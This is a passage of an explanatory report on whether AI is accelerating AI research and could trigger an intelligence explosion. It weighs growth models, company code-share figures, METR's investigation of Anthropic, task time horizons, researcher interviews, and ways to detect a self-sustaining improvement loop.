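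Ord shows that growth becomes infinite in such cases because the generation time keeps shrinking. Large improvements alone can't make it infinite. If each turn takes a year and adds the square of the current level, a starting level of 2 rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the level is still finite on any given date because only a finite number of turns have happened. The same rule in a continuous equation reaches infinity after six months.

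By contrast, if each turn takes half as long as the one before, adding one unit each time is enough to reach infinity in a finite time. But the generation time has to shrink quickly enough. If the turns take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, a million of them take about 14 years, and there is no date by which infinitely many have happened. Infinite growth in a finite time therefore requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the level to keep rising without limit.

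Few people, if any, expect a real machine to become infinitely capable, but the result is useful because it changes what we should expect a fast takeoff to look like. Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. Inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and improving pretraining takes months. An AI agent might rewrite its supporting software in seconds, but those improvements would probably run out soon unless the underlying model changed too.

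More efficient training could shorten the wait for each new model. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company with a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could make its training runs a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful model. Ord accepts that this might work for a while, but expects training times to reach a minimum.

Progress would then accelerate while generation times fell from human to machine speeds, settle into fast exponential growth, and eventually level off. If each generation took at least a month and brought a 20 per cent improvement, for example, AI could improve at most about ninefold in a year. Ord considers even a constant tenfold speed-up in research dangerous.

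A measured r above 1 is therefore only limited evidence of a lasting explosion. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion always reaches infinity in a finite time because improvements happen continuously. If they happen one generation at a time, progress may speed up for several years and then stop accelerating because the generation time can't shrink any further. The value of r could also change as the software improves. Ord therefore wants AI companies to report their generation times.

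### How the choice of measure changes the growth

Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating also depends on how we measure it. The table shows an imaginary system that makes a tenth as many mistakes each year.

| Year | Tasks done correctly | Tasks per mistake | Logarithm of tasks per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 99% | 100 | 2 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 3 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 10,000 | 4 |

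All three columns describe the same progress. The percentage of correct answers levels off, the number of tasks per mistake grows exponentially, and the logarithm of that number rises in a straight line. Chess ratings and the odds of winning likewise describe the same progress on different scales.

Whether growth reaches infinity depends less on the measure. If the number of tasks per mistake became infinite, its logarithm would too, but the percentage of correct answers would only reach 100. Ord notes that METR's time horizon is somewhat like the number of tasks per mistake. In theory, the time horizon could become infinite for a system that did the tested kinds of task perfectly but still couldn't learn from experience or think creatively.

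The standard model has a similar limitation, because A measures efficiency. An r above 1 means AI labour grows faster and faster, but a billion copies of a competent researcher might still fail at a problem that needs a better researcher. Ord sees this as a lower bound, since a company could also use the extra labour to make its models more intelligent.

Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve very quickly at the narrow skills needed to make algorithms more efficient, and more slowly at other work. They consider this more likely in the near term than faster improvement across all abilities. The fastest gains would then probably come in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics.

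## How far does AI already improve AI?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and runs many of their experiments, but people still choose most of the research questions and decide which results to trust. The best outside estimate, which covers only Anthropic, is that progress there has become roughly twice as fast, mostly because of AI. Nobody has shown that this acceleration can sustain itself.

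### The steps of building a model

Research on a new model starts with a question, such as why a training method stops working in larger networks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of its own research, describes "research taste" as the area where people still have an advantage. Research taste means judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite evidence that models can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work.

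AI can often design and code experiments once a person has set the goal. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after 800 combined hours, about ten times what two people work in a normal week, and used about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

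AI is especially good at running an experiment over and over to improve a number. Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run faster while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These figures depend on how inefficient the original program was, so they don't mean that real training runs became 52 times as fast.

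Judging results and deciding what to do next is harder. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. With an equal mix of good and bad moments, it would prefer the model's suggestion about 42 per cent of the time, and so would still choose the researcher's more often. Nobody knows the real mix, and Claude may be biased when judging suggestions from Claude models.

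AI also helps keep training runs going. When a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude tested one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours, while an engineer would normally have needed two or three days. However, Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that people still oversee the computing infrastructure for training.

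The last step is testing the model. AI can run tests and look for bugs, but it is much worse at inventing good tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations for its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

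### What the companies count

AI companies publish several measures of the share of their research and development (R&D) that AI does. These measures count different things, so they are less comparable than they look.

| Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 80% in May 2026 | Lines of code added to the company's production software that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic | Over 90% in September 2026 | Code contributions that Claude wrote |
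| Anthropic | 26% in August 2026 | AI R&D work that Claude led under human supervision |
| Google DeepMind | About 88% in October 2026 | Code changes that still needed a person to steer or contribute |

The 90 per cent figure comes from a securities filing that Infobae described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Engineers still direct and review the code, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude does 90 per cent of the engineering. The 26 per cent figure, up from about 1 per cent early in the year, is closer to a measure of automated research. But Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's contribution, and work that Claude leads may still need a person to set the goal.

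Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company attributed one new model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). At the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His interview remark is weaker evidence than the company's measurements, and he may have been using the term loosely for any AI help with research, though the situation may also have changed between the two statements.

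Chan and colleagues say the best AI systems can now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, citing, among other evidence, OpenAI's own account, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). In 2023, AI could complete only tasks that took people seconds. OpenAI has said that practically all its teams use AI assistance, but we can't tell from that how much faster they work.

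### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

Suppose an experiment takes ten days: one to choose and design it, four to write the code, three to run it and two to interpret the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the experiment takes 6.4 days, so research goes only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the experiment would still take six days.

A researcher could start another experiment while the first one runs. The researcher's own work on each experiment falls from seven days to 3.4, which leaves time for about twice as many. But running them requires twice as much compute, and somebody still has to think of worthwhile experiments.

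Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what that means for research in a personal analysis that some of his colleagues disagree with (Kwa 2026). He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, the total could then at most double, because the rest of the work would limit researchers to twice as many projects. An eightfold rise therefore means that researchers are using much more code per project.

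Kwa uses a standard economic formula in which a researcher's output is the square root of the amount of code times the square root of the other work. Eight times the code therefore gives about 2.8 (√8) times the output. Progress also depends on compute, so he raises 2.8 to the power of 0.55, an exponent estimated by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and gets an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times.

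The result would be lower if AI writes longer programs to do the same job. Kwa roughly estimates that AI code is 1.83 times as long, which would cut the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. One of his more detailed models then gives 1.8 to 2.1 times the output per researcher, which would make R&D only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Researchers may also use AI to write programs of little value, which would lower the estimate further. But AI probably helps with work other than coding, which would raise it.

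According to the filing that Infobae described, Anthropic's engineers were each adding over 45 times as much code by the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Under Kwa's simple formula, this would be a speed-up of about 2.9 times, well above METR's central estimate of 2. The extra code is therefore probably worth less per line than the code people used to write.

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are no more reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much. Anthropic thought overall progress would double only if this gain were about ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers work five times as fast would be enough. Kwa puts the threshold at about 3.5 times.

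People may also misjudge their own speed. Kwa describes an early METR experiment in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Those developers were less used to AI than Anthropic's staff are now, and the tools were much weaker. Gains in speed may also overstate gains in value. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of the work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times.

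### METR's investigation of Anthropic

A better test is whether the company's models are improving faster. METR investigated this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

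METR's main public evidence that AI progress has accelerated is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

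The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 didn't include the newest of them. Outsiders who look only at public models can therefore miss part of the acceleration.

There are also reasons to think 1.9 is too high. The index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved fastest. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

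Outsiders can't fully check the result. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the removed details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. He also says METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

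This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people. Such assistance can still double the pace of research, but it would be weak evidence that Claude is building its own successor.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do by how long they take people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long the successful attempts take. An AI agent then tries each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time.

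A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, and the agent usually finishes them much sooner. Its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

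METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Anthropic puts the more recent doubling time at four months, and Chan and colleagues put it at about three months since 2024. These estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. By Anthropic's figures, the horizon of its models rose from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, or one doubling every 2.7 months. It then took another year to reach 12 hours, or one doubling every four months.

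Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more in spring 2026. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would reach about 11 months of full-time work by mid-2028 if it doubled every four months, and more than four years if it doubled every three.

The starting point is also uncertain. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, but according to its title, these abilities are still getting harder to measure.

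The time horizon is a better measure of technical work than of research ability. Most of METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score, whereas researchers often have to decide what would count as a good answer. The people METR pays to do the tasks also take longer than someone who has worked on a project for months, because they lack that person's background knowledge. So an agent with a 16-hour horizon may be unable to do what an experienced researcher does in two working days.

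### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five came from nonprofits and the rest of industry.

Most of the interviewed researchers at leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Sixteen interviewees doubted explosive growth for technical reasons, but only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Twenty called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

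Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can already produce plenty of both. This is consistent with the evidence from 2026, which shows that AI is much better at running experiments than at deciding which ones are worthwhile.

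The split between companies and universities has several possible explanations. Company researchers see new models earlier, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies, which have a commercial interest in promising it. Academics told Field and colleagues that academic culture rewards scepticism. We can't infer from this sample how common either view is, because only 25 of the 182 people the team invited agreed to take part, and other participants had recommended some of them.

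### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is more sceptical in his essay *Lossy self-improvement*. He accepts that AI helps to build better AI, but expects friction to waste part of each gain and prevent runaway improvement.

Several signs point to such friction. Anthropic says that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing more code, and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

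In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's time horizon greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. The length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts implied. This is a strong objection to treating a benchmark result as a measure of everyday research, although the tasks AI could complete did get longer.

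Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from ordinary trial and error rather than great insights, and that AI is already good at that work. Even if Claude never develops good research taste, each researcher can direct more experiments than before. Models might also acquire judgement in time, as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked.

The loop can also continue despite friction. Suppose a new model could make research 20 per cent more productive, but delays waste half the gain. Research still becomes 10 per cent more productive, so progress speeds up as long as each improvement is less than 10 per cent harder to find than the one before. Lambert's argument therefore depends on how much of the gain friction wastes, which nobody has measured well.

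### How to tell a boost from a loop

A one-time doubling in the pace of research would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that AI progress had become self-sustaining. The table gives three imaginary futures for a company whose models had been gaining 8 points on a capabilities index every six months. Its staff and compute stay the same throughout.

| Six-month period | Boost wears off | Boost lasts | Self-sustaining acceleration |
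|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| Second | 12 | 15 | 19 |
| Third | 10 | 15 | 23 |
| Fourth | 8 | 15 | 29 |

All three futures look the same in the first six months. METR had only a year of data after October 2025, too little to show reliably whether the pace at Anthropic would keep rising.

A sudden jump can be especially misleading because one exceptional model can greatly change the measured rate of improvement. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how Anthropic compared its models' rate of improvement before and after different release dates. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one when the company split the data at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times when it split the data at Opus 4.6, shortly before the unusually capable Mythos Preview.

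Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI could do very little research then, so the cause was probably a new method people had developed.

The clearest sign of a self-sustaining loop would be progress that kept accelerating without faster growth in compute or more researchers. But companies keep adding both. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, and estimates that this alone multiplies the effective input to research by about 1.6 each year. Any test for a loop has to subtract that contribution.

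Companies could also measure AI's contribution more directly by randomly assigning similar research projects to teams using the newest model or the previous one, then comparing the results. METR has had trouble running experiments that ask developers to work without AI because many refuse, but developers would more readily accept using an older model. If each new model brought a larger gain than the last, and the resulting discoveries led to a better model sooner, that would be good evidence of a feedback loop.

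Researchers suggested several milestones to Field and colleagues that now look less useful as signs of self-sustaining acceleration, including writing large amounts of correct code, succeeding in mathematics competitions and discovering new algorithms. AI has since done impressive work in all these areas without a clear acceleration of that kind. Better signs would be AI choosing research questions that turn out to be important, designing tests that experts want to use, and needing less human review without making more mistakes.

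Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms become more efficient, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. These figures from several companies would show whether the acceleration at Anthropic is unusual. They would also make it easier to tell whether AI was causing the acceleration, since a company can also speed up for a year by hiring better researchers or fixing a badly organised training program.
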